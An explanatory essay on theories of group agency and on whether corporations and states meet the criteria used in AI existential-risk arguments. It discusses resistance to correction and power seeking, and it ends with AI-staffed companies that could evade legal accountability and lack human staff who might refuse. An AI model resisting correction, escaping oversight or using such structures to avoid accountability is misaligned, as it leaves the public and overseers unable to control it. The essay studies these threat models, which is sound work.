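The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit developed an influential theory of group agency. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, gives three conditions that an agent must meet:

- It has representations, which are states that encode how things are.
- It has motivations, which are states that encode how it would like things to be.
- It can act on its surroundings in pursuit of its goals, in line with its representations.

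A person who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants some and goes to get it meets all of these conditions. A firm might meet them through its accounts and forecasts, the targets its board sets, and the staff who carry out the board's decisions. Neither a brain nor consciousness is among the conditions.

List thinks that talk of what firms and states want is more than a metaphor. Economists treat firms as rational actors, and scholars of international relations treated the United States and the Soviet Union the same way during the Cold War. He argues that if nobody can explain what these groups do without treating them as agents, that is a reason to believe they are agents. People accept gravity for a similar reason, because it is needed to explain what they observe. The reason is provisional, since a better theory might explain the same behaviour without group agents.

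This argument covers only some groups. The pedestrians on a street at a given moment are not an agent, because calling them one explains nothing. List also excludes workers who go on strike and villagers who cooperate to provide something for the whole village, because the agents are still the individuals, even though they act together. A trade union with elected officers and a strike fund would be a better candidate. Even if its members disagreed sharply about what it should do, it could still be an agent if explaining its overall behaviour required treating it as one.

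### The judges' paradox

Suppose three judges have to decide whether a defendant is liable for breaking a contract. By law, the defendant is liable only if a valid contract existed and the defendant broke it.

| | Was there a valid contract? | Did the defendant break it? | Is the defendant liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
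| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority answers are inconsistent even though each judge's own answers are consistent. Most of the judges think there was a contract, most think the defendant broke it, and most think the defendant isn't liable. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox. In *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, Pettit (2003) generalises it as the "discursive dilemma" and argues that it will arise for any group that commits itself to purposes.

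If the court votes only on liability, the defendant wins, but the court has no agreed reasons for its decision. If it instead votes on the two premises and accepts what follows from them, the defendant loses, although only Judge A thinks that is the right result.

According to Pettit, groups with purposes are bound to apply reason to the judgements they make as a group. Suppose a hospital's board decides in January that it should build a new ward if it can afford one, and decides in March that it can afford one. If most members then vote against building it, the board has to reverse an earlier decision or contradict itself. A board that often contradicted itself would be hard to work with, because nobody could rely on its decisions.

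The paradox suggests that a group's judgements are not simply those of its members. A court that votes on the premises finds the defendant liable, although most of its judges disagree. Knowing what each judge thinks about liability is not enough to work out the court's verdict. If Judges B and C had both answered no to both premises, there would still be one judge for liability and two against, but the court would have found for the defendant.

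### Individualist objections

However, one can work out the verdict from the judges' votes on the premises and the court's rule for combining them. An individualist, who thinks only people are agents, can call this a complete explanation. The paradox shows that a group can accept a conclusion most of its members reject, but it doesn't show that the group has a mind of its own.

Members may also vote strategically. Judge B believes there was a contract but thinks the defendant shouldn't have to pay. If B expects the court to find the defendant liable, B can change the result by voting that there was no contract. If C also votes strategically, by denying that the defendant broke the contract, the court will reject both premises, even though two of the three judges believe each of them. This is easy to explain if one knows what B and C wanted, but it would puzzle someone who treated the court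 as a single agent weighing the evidence.

This is a serious problem for List's argument, which requires that treating the group as an agent be indispensable to explaining its behaviour. A defender could answer that strategic voting is not always practical. Judges, for example, often have to give written reasons, and B would find it hard to write convincing reasons for a view B doesn't hold. So the argument may succeed for only some groups.

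One can also take the paradox as evidence for the opposite conclusion, that groups are not rational agents. If a court's view on each question is whatever most of its judges think, then the court has inconsistent views.

Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, recounts a similar dispute about corporations. The philosopher Peter French argued that a corporation's organisation chart and decision-making rules form an internal decision structure, which combines individuals' intentions into a corporate decision. Manuel Velasquez replied that a corporation's actions always originate in its members. He held that a person's intentions exist in a conscious mind, while a corporation has intentions only in an "as if" sense, either by analogy or because somebody has declared that people should treat it as having them.

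Velasquez's objection matters a great deal for deciding whether a corporation deserves blame, but less for predicting what the corporation will do next, since we may be able to do that by treating it as if it had intentions.

### Behaviour and internal structure

The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for predicting what something will do by interpreting it as if it had beliefs and desires. Under his test, something is an agent if this works well over a wide range of its behaviour. It works for people and complex animals, but not for volcanoes, which people predict better from physical causes. List notes that people often apply Dennett's test to organisations.

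Shea, in *Representation and Agency*, distinguishes tests of this kind from those that require real internal representations. Writing about AI systems, he argues that accounts based on real representations should also require some unity of purpose. This requirement might matter for groups such as hospitals. A hospital's records and budgets represent its patients and its money, and anyone with permission can read them, which is much easier than reading the contents of a brain. But if its departments mostly compete for funds, the hospital has little unity of purpose despite its many representations.

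### A causal test

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) develops a mathematical version of the behavioural approach. On this account, a group is a collective agent if we can predict its joint behaviour, including how it responds to interventions, by treating that behaviour as the rational pursuit of a goal. The group does not need a leader. An improvising jazz ensemble, for example, might qualify.

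An intervention is a deliberate change to some part of a system. If a whole crowd is walking north, an observer might think that its goal is to reach the railway station. One could test this by closing the station and seeing whether the crowd turned round. The test has five steps:

1. Build a detailed causal model of the members. It includes what each one decides, how the decisions affect the world, and each member's policy, or rule for deciding.
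2. Build a simpler model in which one decision-maker stands in for several members.
3. Specify which parts of the detailed model correspond to which parts of the simple one, and how to translate an intervention on the detailed model into one on the simple model.
4. Check that the models agree. Making a change in the detailed model must lead to the same outcomes, with the same probabilities, as making the translated change in the simple one.
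5. Check that the decision-maker in the simple model is rational. In every situation that the model covers, it must choose a policy that gives it the highest expected value of some utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome.

The main example is an actor-critic system, a common design for AI programs that learn from rewards. The critic tries to predict accurately how much reward each action will bring, and the actor tries to choose actions for which the critic predicts a high reward. The whole system seems to try to maximise the reward, even though neither part does.

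Suppose the actor can choose between two actions. Action 1 leads to a good state 80% of the time and a bad state 20% of the time, and action 0 has the reverse odds. The system receives a reward of 1 with a probability of 90% in the good state and 10% in the bad one. The expected reward is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 for action 1 and 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26 for action 0. An accurate critic predicts these values, so the actor chooses action 1. If someone swaps the reward probabilities of the two states, the critic's predictions swap too, and the actor changes to action 0. A single agent seeking the reward would also choose action 1 before the swap and action 0 after it.

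Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this holds for any probabilities, so a model with one reward-seeking agent is a valid simplification of the model with two parts. This explains how the system can have an incentive that neither part appears to have. The combined agent has an incentive to influence the state of the world, because the state determines its reward. A standard method for finding a single agent's incentives suggests that neither the actor nor the critic has this incentive when each is analysed separately, so an engineer who checked each part on its own could miss it.

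The simple model has no variable for the critic, so it cannot be used to predict what would happen if someone tampered with the critic. Whether a group passes the test can therefore depend on which interventions one wants to predict.

### Excluding trivial agents

If every system that can be described as maximising a utility function counted as an agent, everything would be an agent. One could describe a rock as having a utility function that gives every outcome the same value, so that whatever the rock does is the best it could do. This description fits anything the rock might do, so it can't be used to predict the rock's behaviour.

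Jørgensen and colleagues therefore define a non-trivial agent as one whose policy, and not just its actions, differs between at least two situations. An ordinary thermostat turns the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm, but it always follows the same policy. If someone rewired the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still turn it on when the room was cold, whereas a person who wanted to be warm would change their policy.

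They also prove that a group is not a non-trivial agent if three conditions hold, roughly because a combination of fixed rules is itself a fixed rule. First, every member has a fixed policy, whatever happens elsewhere in the system. Second, every possible change in the simple model corresponds to a change that someone could make in the detailed one. Third, the simple model keeps all the distinctions between the inputs to the group's decision.

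The condition about inputs is there because a careless summary can make a group look like an agent. Suppose the residents of a town always drive when it rains and always walk when it snows, and a model records both as "bad weather". If the climate gets colder, the town will seem to have changed its response to bad weather, although every resident still follows the same rules.

The proposition applies to a network of ordinary thermostats. It does not show whether a committee is an agent, because it does not cover people, who change their policies when their circumstances change. Jørgensen and colleagues call it a first example of such a theorem and say a more complete theory is needed.

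A group can share a goal without being a single agent. Suppose two colleagues can each use an old program or a new one. Each gets a payoff of 1 if both use the old program, 2 if both use the new one and 0 if they choose differently. If both now use the old program, neither gains by switching alone, so they may stay with it. A single agent choosing for both would always choose the new program. The colleagues would behave like that agent if each assumed that the other would adapt to their choice. Whether a group is an agent can therefore depend on how its members reason about one another.

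### Voting in a simulated world

Jørgensen and colleagues used a simulation to measure how well different voting systems turn the citizens of a country into one agent. There were five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, and each country voted on how much to pollute. Each citizen had a utility function of this form:

utility = a × q − b × q² − d × Q²

Here q is the pollution from the citizen's own country and Q is the world total. The numbers a, b and d differ from citizen to citizen. The first two terms mean that citizens gain from their own country's pollution up to a point, and the last term means that they lose from the world's total pollution. The interventions lowered a for some citizens, as a tax or a campaign might.

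The simple model treats each country as one agent with a utility function of the same form, using A, B and D in place of a, b and d. If each country chooses its best level given what the others do, its pollution is

q = A ÷ (2B) − (D ÷ B) × Q

Suppose two countries both have A = 12, B = 1 and D = 0.5. Each chooses a pollution level of q = 3, for a total of 6. If a tax in one country lowers its A to 8, that country cuts its pollution to 1.5 and the other raises its own to 3.5. The simple model can therefore predict how one country will react to another's policy without tracking every voter.

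The paper compares three voting systems. Under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) voting, citizens report their preferences, payments give them a reason to be honest, and the country chooses the level that maximises its citizens' total utility. Under median voting, the country adopts the middle vote. Under a random dictator, one citizen chosen at random decides for the country.

For each system, they trained a neural network on 1,000 examples to translate changes in the citizens' preferences into changes in the countries' utility functions, then tested it on 500 new cases. The baseline always predicted the result from before any intervention. The errors below are averages, summed over the five countries.

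| Voting system | Error when treating countries as agents | Baseline error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

The simulation's set-up guaranteed the VCG result. Utility functions of the form above add up to a function of the same form, so under VCG voting each country is exactly the kind of agent that the simple model describes. The small remaining error comes from estimating the model. The median result is better evidence, because nothing in the set-up guaranteed that a country ruled by its median vote would behave like one agent.

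The random dictator result is harder to interpret. Every dictator in the simulation was perfectly rational, so each country had an agent in charge at any moment. The model failed because it couldn't predict which citizen that would be, even though Jørgensen and colleagues supplied an average of the citizens' own values for one of its two inputs. A group that has an agent can therefore score badly because the observer doesn't know enough about that agent.

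The simulation is a proof of concept, and Jørgensen and colleagues chose simplicity over realism. They tested one kind of intervention on one kind of decision. A real country might respond to a fuel tax much as a single agent would, but split into factions over a proposal to change its borders.

### Agency and the frame of description

The causal test requires somebody to choose the variables and the interventions. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that every judgement about agency depends on such choices. They start from a common definition with four parts, and claim that each part is relative to what they call a reference frame:

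- An agent has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which one could count as part of the person or as part of the environment.
- It is the source of its own actions. A wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it is not the source of its fall, while a bird is the source of its flapping. But in a causal model, the answer can depend on which variables the model includes.
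- It has a goal. Since one can describe even a rock as having a goal, one needs a further principle to separate meaningful goals from meaningless ones.
- It adapts its behaviour to what happens. A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change in output counts, and not adaptive if only a change in the rule counts.

All of these choices arise for a firm. Its boundary could include only its employees, or also the contractors who do most of its work. If it closes a factory after a change in the law, the source of the action could be either the board or the government. Its goal might be profit, or growth that pays its managers well. A shop that raises its prices by a fixed formula whenever costs rise adapts in one sense but not in the other.

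Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal proof for later work. A critic could also dispute their claim that the choice of frame is arbitrary, since some frames lead to much better predictions than others. They themselves suggest that predictive power could be used to choose between frames. For example, a frame that counts a firm's contractors as part of the firm might predict its output well, while one that counts everyone called Smith as part of it would be useless.

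Enactivists, another school, tie agency to the way living things maintain themselves. As Fourie describes their account, an agent must draw its own boundary, not just have one drawn by an observer. Firms would be awkward cases because they decide whom to hire, but the law and their contracts also determine their boundaries.

Some facts stay the same across frames even when others don't. A passenger walking along a train has a different speed when measured from the train than from the platform, but observers in both places agree about whether the train hits the buffers. Similarly, two observers could disagree about whether a firm is an agent but agree about how much pollution it causes.

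### Legal and moral agency

Much of the argument about whether corporations are agents mixes different kinds of agency. Fourie separates them with three distinctions. Agency can be legal or moral, its bearer can be an individual or a collective, and that bearer can be human or non-human. Together these give eight types, which Fourie sorts by how widely people accept them:

| Status | Types of agency |
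|---|---|
| Conventional | Individual human agency, both moral and legal; the legal agency of non-human collectives, such as corporations |
| Contested | The moral and legal agency of human collectives, such as nations; the moral agency of non-human collectives |
| Controversial | The legal and moral agency of non-human individuals, such as an AI system |

Fourie classes the corporation itself as non-human, whereas Carlsmith counts corporations as human agents because they consist of people. The difference matters if a definition of dangerous AI excludes human agents, because that definition would exclude corporations under Carlsmith's classification but could include them under Fourie's.

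Legal agency is the ability to create, change or end rights and duties by acting. Kuipers's examples of what a corporation can do, such as signing contracts and owning property, show that it has legal agency but not that it has goals of its own. A company that exists only on paper may own a house for years without making a decision, and a criminal gang may plan and act as a unit without legal recognition.

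Moral agency requires more than the conditions that List and Pettit set. List distinguishes it from intentional agency, which requires only pursuing goals in line with beliefs. Something could be very good at pursuing its goals without being able to consider whether they were right. The argument about existential risk depends only on intentional agency, and denying that corporations can be morally responsible is not enough to show that they lack it.

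### Degrees of agency and danger

Dennett's test and the causal test both allow for degrees, because treating a group as an agent can give more or less accurate predictions over a wider or narrower range of interventions. A family firm might respond to a change in prices almost exactly as one person would, but stop acting as one when somebody offers to buy it. A single percentage can't capture this, because the figure would depend on the interventions chosen and on the baseline. Saying that the firm acts as one agent about prices but not about its own sale is still more informative than arguing about whether it is an agent.

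A group can pass any of these tests and still be harmless. A string quartet has shared aims, knows its surroundings and adjusts when one player slows down, but it doesn't seek great resources and anyone can stop it. The tests for agency mainly show whether a group plans and has aims, not whether those aims conflict with human survival or whether anyone could stop the group. Firms, states and groups of AI systems need a separate check against those criteria.

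Failing a test is not proof of safety either. The countries under random dictators failed, but they still polluted.

Whether we call a group one agent or several may make little difference, as the two countries from the earlier example show. When each pollutes 3, each has a utility of 12 × 3 − 3² − 0.5 × 6² = 9. Both would prefer that they each cut back to 2, which would give each a utility of 12, but neither has a reason to cut back alone. Their joint behaviour is exactly what one agent would do if it valued the gains to both countries but counted the harm from world pollution for only one of them. By the causal test, the pair can therefore count as a single agent with an aim that neither country has. One could equally describe them as two agents with no one in charge, and the amount of pollution would be the same.

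## Do firms and states meet the criteria?

Many firms and states pass at least one of the tests for group agency, but that does not make them dangerous. In 2012, the information scientist Sebastian Benthall argued that some of them might be, for much the same reasons that people give for worrying about AI. By an organisation he meant a group of people who coordinate somehow, together with the computers they use. His argument runs roughly as follows:

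1. Organisations have preferences. Economists routinely model them as ranking outcomes.
2. They have a lot of optimisation power, and are often far better than any one person at the tasks their goals require.
3. They can improve their own thinking by hiring analysts, buying computers and paying for AI research.
4. A system with superhuman abilities that keeps improving its own thinking could threaten people if its motives are very unlike theirs.
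5. So people should worry if any organisation has such motives.

Benthall thought organisations were a more pressing problem than AI, though he did not dispute the logic of the argument about AI. His conclusion applies only to organisations with inhuman motives, and he did not show which ones have them. Someone could accept every step of his argument and still think that most companies pursue profit in ways people can tolerate.

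### Which skills count?

Muehlhauser objected to the second step because he thought a superhuman intelligence must be at least as good as people at nearly every skill they use to achieve their goals, including proving theorems, manipulating others and composing music. A company may be better than most people at drilling for oil, but no company is better than people at everything. He added that skulls limit the size of the brains in an organisation, while an AI could fill a warehouse.

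Benthall answered that only the skills relevant to an organisation's goals should count, so an oil company is no less intelligent because it can't write a symphony. He also pointed out that large organisations already have warehouses full of computers.

One critic replied that this rule would make the chess computer Deep Blue broadly intelligent, since chess was its only goal. Benthall asked the critic to imagine a machine that could learn anything but had a narrow goal, in a world where maintaining unused skills took resources. The machine would discard those skills, but it would be odd to conclude that it was no longer a problem. The critic then said that what matters is the ability to learn new skills, which Deep Blue lacked. Benthall accepted this and observed that an organisation can gain a skill by hiring someone who has it, such as a flute player.

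This is a good answer, because hiring does give organisations new abilities. But it usually gives them the skills of the best person available, and the argument about AI concerns a system better than that person. The dispute about music does not affect Carlsmith's criterion, which covers only skills that bring power.

### Corporations as artificial creatures

Kuipers reached a similar conclusion from the definition in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook, which counts as an agent anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. A thermostat meets this definition, so meeting it doesn't establish much by itself. Kuipers added that corporations have goals, make plans and draw conclusions from what they know. Some of their knowledge is in databases and memos, but most is in the minds and skills of their members. They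 reason partly through fixed procedures and partly by having members check one another's decisions against the corporation's priorities.

Kuipers counted ordinary companies as "corporate entities", along with charities, trade unions, churches and governments. In his view, a tiny company is hardly distinct from its founder, while a large one is a separate agent from even its most powerful member. His evidence is that Apple fired its co-founder Steve Jobs in 1985. He accepted the individualist's point that other managers got rid of Jobs, and that they did so through office politics, but argued that this was also how the corporation made its decision, much as a brain decides through competition between its neurons.

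Kuipers thought the worst outcome for people would be subjugation, not extinction, and compared it to the position of chickens and dairy cows. Subjugation would be an existential catastrophe only if it were permanent, and he did not argue that it would be. He thought people could avoid it by changing the laws that create corporations, although corporations have become powerful enough to influence those changes.

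### Where groups beat individuals

Bostrom distinguished three ways a system could be superintelligent: it could think much faster than people, combine many minds into a much more capable whole, or think thoughts of a quality that people cannot reach. AISafety.info, a website that explains AI risk to newcomers, says that corporations come closest to the collective kind, but that Bostrom reserved the term "collective superintelligence" for systems much more powerful than any current human group. A company can design every part of a smartphone at once, but it could not write an operating system in a minute, however many programmers it hired. The site also suggests that ten thousand average physicists working together would probably have failed to invent general relativity, where Einstein succeeded. Nobody can test this, but it illustrates how adding more thinkers might not improve the quality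 of their thinking.

Arbital draws a similar contrast between designing an airliner and playing Go, and adds an example from chess. In 1999, the world chess champion Garry Kasparov won an internet game against a team that anyone could join and that chose its moves by vote. One game is weak evidence, and a company would not choose its strategy by public vote, but the game does show that a very large number of people can fail to outplay one very good player.

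Some tasks can't be divided among workers, but a group can still choose the best of several attempts. Suppose that each employee proposes an advertising campaign, and that the quality of the proposals follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. If the firm always picks the best proposal, its campaign will score about 123 on average with ten employees, 138 with a hundred and 149 with a thousand. Each tenfold increase in staff brings a smaller gain. A real firm would do worse, because colleagues often have similar ideas and managers don't always recognise the best one. When AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, it made one move that an expert commentator took for a mistake. A committee would probably have rejected that move if an employee had suggested it.

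But AlphaGo is also a problem for Arbital's position, because a company built it. Arbital was right that in 2010 a huge company could have played Go no better than its best player. Six years later, a company could beat a champion by building a machine to play for it. Benthall counted an organisation's computers as part of the organisation. On that view, the company had become superhuman at Go, so organisations are not always bound by the limits of human groups.

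Speed is a harder limit to overcome. A newspaper with 200 reporters can cover 200 stories in a day, but it can't write one story 200 times as fast as a single reporter. Large organisations often react more slowly than their members would alone, because decisions pass through several people. This makes firms easier to control, since even a slow government can sometimes keep up with them.

### Do organisations improve how they think?

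Arbital's entry argues that companies show little interest in improving their basic methods of thinking. Its example is the internal prediction market, in which employees bet on questions such as whether a project will finish on time. The prices combine what many employees know and can be more accurate than the official forecast. Very few companies have set one up, perhaps because the results often embarrass overconfident managers. When companies do try to improve, they may end up adding more rules and bureaucracy.

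Benthall gave a counterexample from software companies. Programmers use an issue tracker, a program for listing faults and assigning people to fix them. If they improve the tracker, they can fix every program more efficiently, including the tracker itself. His critics granted that organisations improve themselves in ways like this, but replied that each improvement leads to less than one further improvement of the same size, so the process dies away. The disagreement is about the returns on reinvestment. An example can't settle it, and data on how groups and companies perform as they grow are more useful.

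### Evidence from small groups

If groups had a general intelligence of their own, a group that did well at one task would tend to do well at others. *Collective intelligence in teams* explains that this idea is modelled on earlier research on individuals. People who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern with a single number, the g-factor. The equivalent for groups is the c-factor. In 2010, Anita Woolley and colleagues reported evidence for it from 699 people who worked on various tasks in groups of two to five. They found that a group's c-factor was not strongly related to its members' individual intelligence.

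Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, combined later results from 857 groups. They found a correlation of 0.26 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.40) between a group's c-factor and its performance on other tasks, which accounts for about 7% of the differences in performance. Most of the studies did not control for the members' own intelligence, so part of this modest effect might come from having clever members.

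*High-performing teams* reports that Rowe and colleagues also compared members' IQ scores with group performance and found a correlation of only 0.06. This seems to favour the c-factor, but the result came from just five samples, and Rowe and colleagues warned against drawing that conclusion yet. The same paper describes work by Graf-Drasch and colleagues, who found a single c-factor only for well-structured tasks such as logic puzzles. They needed several separate factors for tasks that involved planning, creativity or conflicting motives, which make up most of the work of running a company.

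Groups may have some general ability that their members' abilities don't explain, but the evidence is modest. It comes from small teams and may not carry over to a firm with 100,000 employees.

### Evidence from companies

Luís Bettencourt and Geoffrey West, who study cities and companies with methods from physics, examined data on more than 23,000 listed companies. They found that profit per employee falls as the number of employees grows, which West attributed to bureaucracy. In cities, by contrast, they found that productivity per person rises with size, so people do not always become less productive in larger groups.

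The fall in profit per employee as companies grow is better evidence against explosive self-improvement than against danger, because total profit can still rise. If 1,000 employees bring in £50,000 of profit each, the company makes £50 million. If it grows to 100,000 employees and the figure falls to £20,000, it makes £2 billion and can afford far more lobbyists and computers.

In *Scaling laws and a general theory for the growth of public companies*, Zhang (2021) studied growth directly, using data on 31,553 American companies over nearly 70 years and 3,160 Chinese companies over 24 years. In both countries, sales rose less than proportionally with a company's assets, following nearly the same rule despite the two economies' very different histories. The resulting theory predicts that assets grow as a power of time, which is slower in the long run than exponential growth.

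This corresponds to the simple model of self-improvement with p below 1. Suppose sales are proportional to assets raised to the power 0.9 (an illustrative figure), and every company adds the same fraction of its sales to its assets each year. A company with 1,000 times the assets of another has only about 500 times the sales, so its assets grow at about half the percentage rate. Companies do reinvest in themselves, as Benthall said, but typical ones seem to get diminishing returns. However, assets measure wealth, not intelligence, and a general pattern does not rule out an exceptional company.

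In *The mortality of companies*, Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015) used records of more than 25,000 listed North American companies from 1950 to 2009 to study how long companies last. In every industry, about half of the companies disappeared from the market within a decade. Old companies were about as likely to disappear as young ones. At that rate, about 31 of every 1,000 companies would remain after 50 years.

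Daepp and colleagues found no sign that older companies are better at surviving. One might expect them to be if, as Kuipers argued, competition gives corporations a drive to survive because those that protect their wealth outlast the others. The finding doesn't refute him, because young rivals may be improving just as quickly. A company that merges with another also leaves the market, but its staff and factories may carry on. An owner who sells a company for a good price has achieved the company's purpose, even if the company then ceases to exist.

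Listed companies are also unusual, since most firms never reach a stock exchange. *On the Mortality of Companies* uses data on more than 500,000 start-ups for each founding year from 1994. These firms survived longer than firms in similar data from 1947 to 1954, so the typical lifespan of a company has changed and might change again.

### Does the argument prove too much?

Grace describes the world we would see if she is right that the argument about AI proves too much when applied to corporations. Large systems would seek power and do things far beyond any individual's ability. Their goals would differ from human goals but overlap enough that many people would be glad to have these systems. They would cause problems that people and other organised groups could keep more or less under control. She thinks the present world is something like this.

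Some defenders of the AI argument reply that corporations have no clear way of becoming more powerful than all of humanity. Each one employs only a small part of the population, its members have partly different aims, and coordinating them is difficult. These defenders expect people to keep building more capable AI systems until one could take over the world, but they do not claim that an AI slightly more capable than a person could do so.

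The evidence on companies' growth supports this reply, and Grace can accept it, because it identifies the kind of difference she said the argument should mention. The remaining disagreement is about AI, and evidence about corporations cannot settle it. Grace doubts that a feedback loop in AI research must be fast, and that intelligence always wins out over money, allies and social standing.

*Governments pose larger risks than corporations* objects that she chose the wrong example. If the most powerful AI systems would pose the largest risks, they should be compared with the most powerful human organisations. The governments of the United States and China are much more powerful than any company. Governments have built large stockpiles of nuclear weapons and have apparently come close to using them several times. Some have seized a great deal of power and brought disaster on many people.

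No state has yet destroyed civilisation, but this is only limited evidence that none will. If the chance of a full nuclear war were 0.5% a year, there would be a 67% chance of getting through 80 years without one, but only a 61% chance of getting through the following century. Someone who had lived through those 80 years might wrongly conclude that the system was safe.

Grace's rewritten argument seems absurd because few people think that corporations threaten humanity's existence. It seems less absurd with "state" in place of "corporation", since many people already think that nuclear-armed states pose a serious risk. But nuclear weapons threaten everyone mainly because several states have them and might fight, which is a different risk from one superior agent taking control. *Governments pose larger risks than corporations* concludes only that it is unclear whether the record of governments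 supports or undermines the AI argument.

### Applying the criteria to a firm

The table gives a verdict on each of the six criteria for a very large firm and for a powerful state with nuclear weapons.

| Criterion | Large firm | Powerful state |
|---|---|---|
| Broad competence beyond people's | Partly. It excels at work that divides. | Partly, over a wider range that includes war and espionage. |
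| Planning with a model of the world | Yes | Yes |
| An aim in conflict with human survival | Not usually, but it may accept risks to others for profit. | Not usually, but it may threaten mass killing to deter enemies. |
| Pursuit of resources and self-preservation | Yes for money, less reliably for survival | Yes |
| Resistance to correction | Yes, mostly by legal means | Yes, by force if necessary |
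| No rival able to stop it | No | Often true at home, false abroad |

A profit-seeking firm needs customers, so it has no reason to kill everyone. Grace makes a similar point about hypothetical AI systems that try to increase Amazon's market share. Such systems might lead people to buy far too much from Amazon, but murdering everyone would never be the best strategy.

The firm might still risk human extinction. Suppose a firm worth £10 billion can earn an extra £200 million from a project with a 1% chance of killing everyone. The most it can lose is its own value, so its expected loss is 1% of £10 billion, or £100 million. If it cared only about money, it would go ahead. An aim can therefore conflict with human survival even when extinction would also ruin whoever pursues it.

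Real companies do not pursue only profit. Lawyers often cite *Dodge v. Ford*, a 1919 American case, as requiring directors to work primarily for shareholders' profit. But Kuipers concluded from later cases and legal scholarship that companies may also consider their employees, the public and the environment if they can justify this by the shareholders' long-term interests. In the example, the directors and employees would also be risking their own lives, and many would refuse. Arbital makes the same point about tobacco companies, which have done great harm but consist of people who might object to their own destruction.

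Members' private interests also restrain companies from less extreme acts. If an executive arranged the murder of a competitor's chief executive, the company would get most of the benefit and the executive would go to prison. This conflict makes firms less consistent in pursuing their aims, and safer. But private interests can also make firms less safe, as when a manager hides a dangerous fault to protect a bonus.

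Firms resist correction. They fight regulators in court, lobby for weaker laws and move their headquarters to countries with more favourable ones. Kuipers notes that they can also set up dummy companies to hide who is responsible. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) treats corporations and governments as having superhuman capabilities, and points out that the law has had to deal with harm from them for centuries. It adds that the law changes in response to the actors it is meant to control. If a firm can help to rewrite the rules that restrain it, its obedience to those rules is weaker evidence that it is safe.

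A firm most clearly fails the last criterion, because it has competitors of similar size and a determined government can fine it, break it up or imprison its directors. However, these limits are external to the firm. *Governments pose larger risks than corporations* suggests that some corporations would keep nuclear weapons if governments let them. A company with weak enough neighbours could come to behave like a state, as the English East India Company did. It had its own army and ruled much of India until the British government took over in 1858.

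### Applying the criteria to a state

A state can get resources in the ways a firm does, and also by taxing, conscripting and conquering. An employee who dislikes a company's plans can resign, but a soldier who refuses to fight may face prison. States also make the laws that would restrain them. Courts and elections can correct a government from inside, but a government that controls the army may ignore both.

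Governments, unlike companies, are supposed to protect their citizens, but whether this makes a state's aims safer depends on how people choose the government. *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), a reply to an essay by the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang, describes politics as optimising for electability, much as capitalism optimises for money. Elections select politicians who are good at winning them, and those politicians may or may not keep people safe. A dictator needs only enough support to stay in power. Even a government that sincerely wants to protect its citizens may build nuclear weapons to do it.

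The main check on a powerful state is other states. No world government can arrest its leaders, as a national government can arrest a company's directors. The threat of war usually keeps states with conflicting goals from destroying each other, but that threat is also one of the dangers. No government has ever ruled everyone or lasted forever. *Governments pose larger risks than corporations* considers it plausible, though not probable, that new technology or economic change could end both patterns. A government that ruled the whole world and could not be removed would fully meet the last criterion, because it could permanently take away people's control of their future without having an unusual aim or wanting anyone to die.

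States also depend on their members. A modern soldier could defeat many ancient ones, but no single soldier can take over even a small city. Someone planning a coup has to persuade others to join and then trust them, even though by joining they have shown that they are willing to break their promises. This is one reason coups often fail. A ruler has a similar problem, since an order to fire on a crowd achieves nothing if the soldiers refuse.

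### What if AI replaced the staff?

Carlsmith noted that his reasons for setting corporations aside would not hold for a corporation with no humans in it. Some differences between today's firms and the dangerous system are matters of degree, and AI staff could shrink them. A decision that has to pass through five managers who each take a day takes a working week, whereas AI managers might make it in minutes. They might also have fewer of the conflicting interests that seem to make large companies inefficient, though nobody has yet shown that a very large AI company would avoid diminishing returns.

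Regulators would find it harder to keep up with such a company, even if it broke no laws. *Superintelligence and Law* warns that AI agents could obey existing laws and still do harm, because those laws were not written for systems with superhuman speed and scale.

Other limits exist only because organisations need people. Companies need workers who are healthy enough to work, and states need soldiers and taxpayers. This gives even a selfish ruler some reason to keep people alive and reasonably content. If machines did all the work and fighting, that reason would disappear, along with the chance that an employee would report a crime or a soldier would refuse an order.

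Some checks would remain if AI systems replaced a company's staff, because the change would not by itself affect who owns the company, what its owners want or which rivals it has. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a new kind of legal entity, the "algorithmic corporation", which humans would own but AI systems would run without continuous supervision. The proposal is partly meant to tie the AI systems' actions to particular human owners. That could preserve the threat of legal punishment, but the company would still lack employees who might refuse to take part.

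*Human Indignity* (2018) presents companies controlled by AI systems as a greater concern. Such a company could create a second company to commit a crime and then shut it down, leaving nobody to hold responsible. It could also grow rich just by investing. The paper calculates that $1 million invested for 150 years at the past century's rate of return would become $1.6 trillion.

That calculation assumes a return of about 10% a year and ignores inflation. If prices rose by 3% a year, the fortune would be worth about $19 billion in today's money, which would make its owner very rich but not uniquely powerful. The calculation also assumes that the company survives. At the mortality rate that Daepp and colleagues found for listed companies, the chance of lasting 150 years is about 1 in 33,000. An AI company might last longer than a human one, but anyone making the argument would also have to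 show that.

The loss of human refusal seems a more serious problem. Suppose a criminal plan needs 20 employees, and each independently has a 10% chance of refusing. The chance that all 20 agree is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If the company replaces them with 20 copies of one AI system that always make the same choice, and that system also has a 10% chance of refusing, the plan goes ahead 90% of the time. The same uniformity would help if developers could make the system reliable. If it had a 99.9% chance of refusing, the plan would go ahead only 0.1% of the time, and the company would be much harder to misuse than one with human staff.

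## Can a process that nobody directs meet the criteria?

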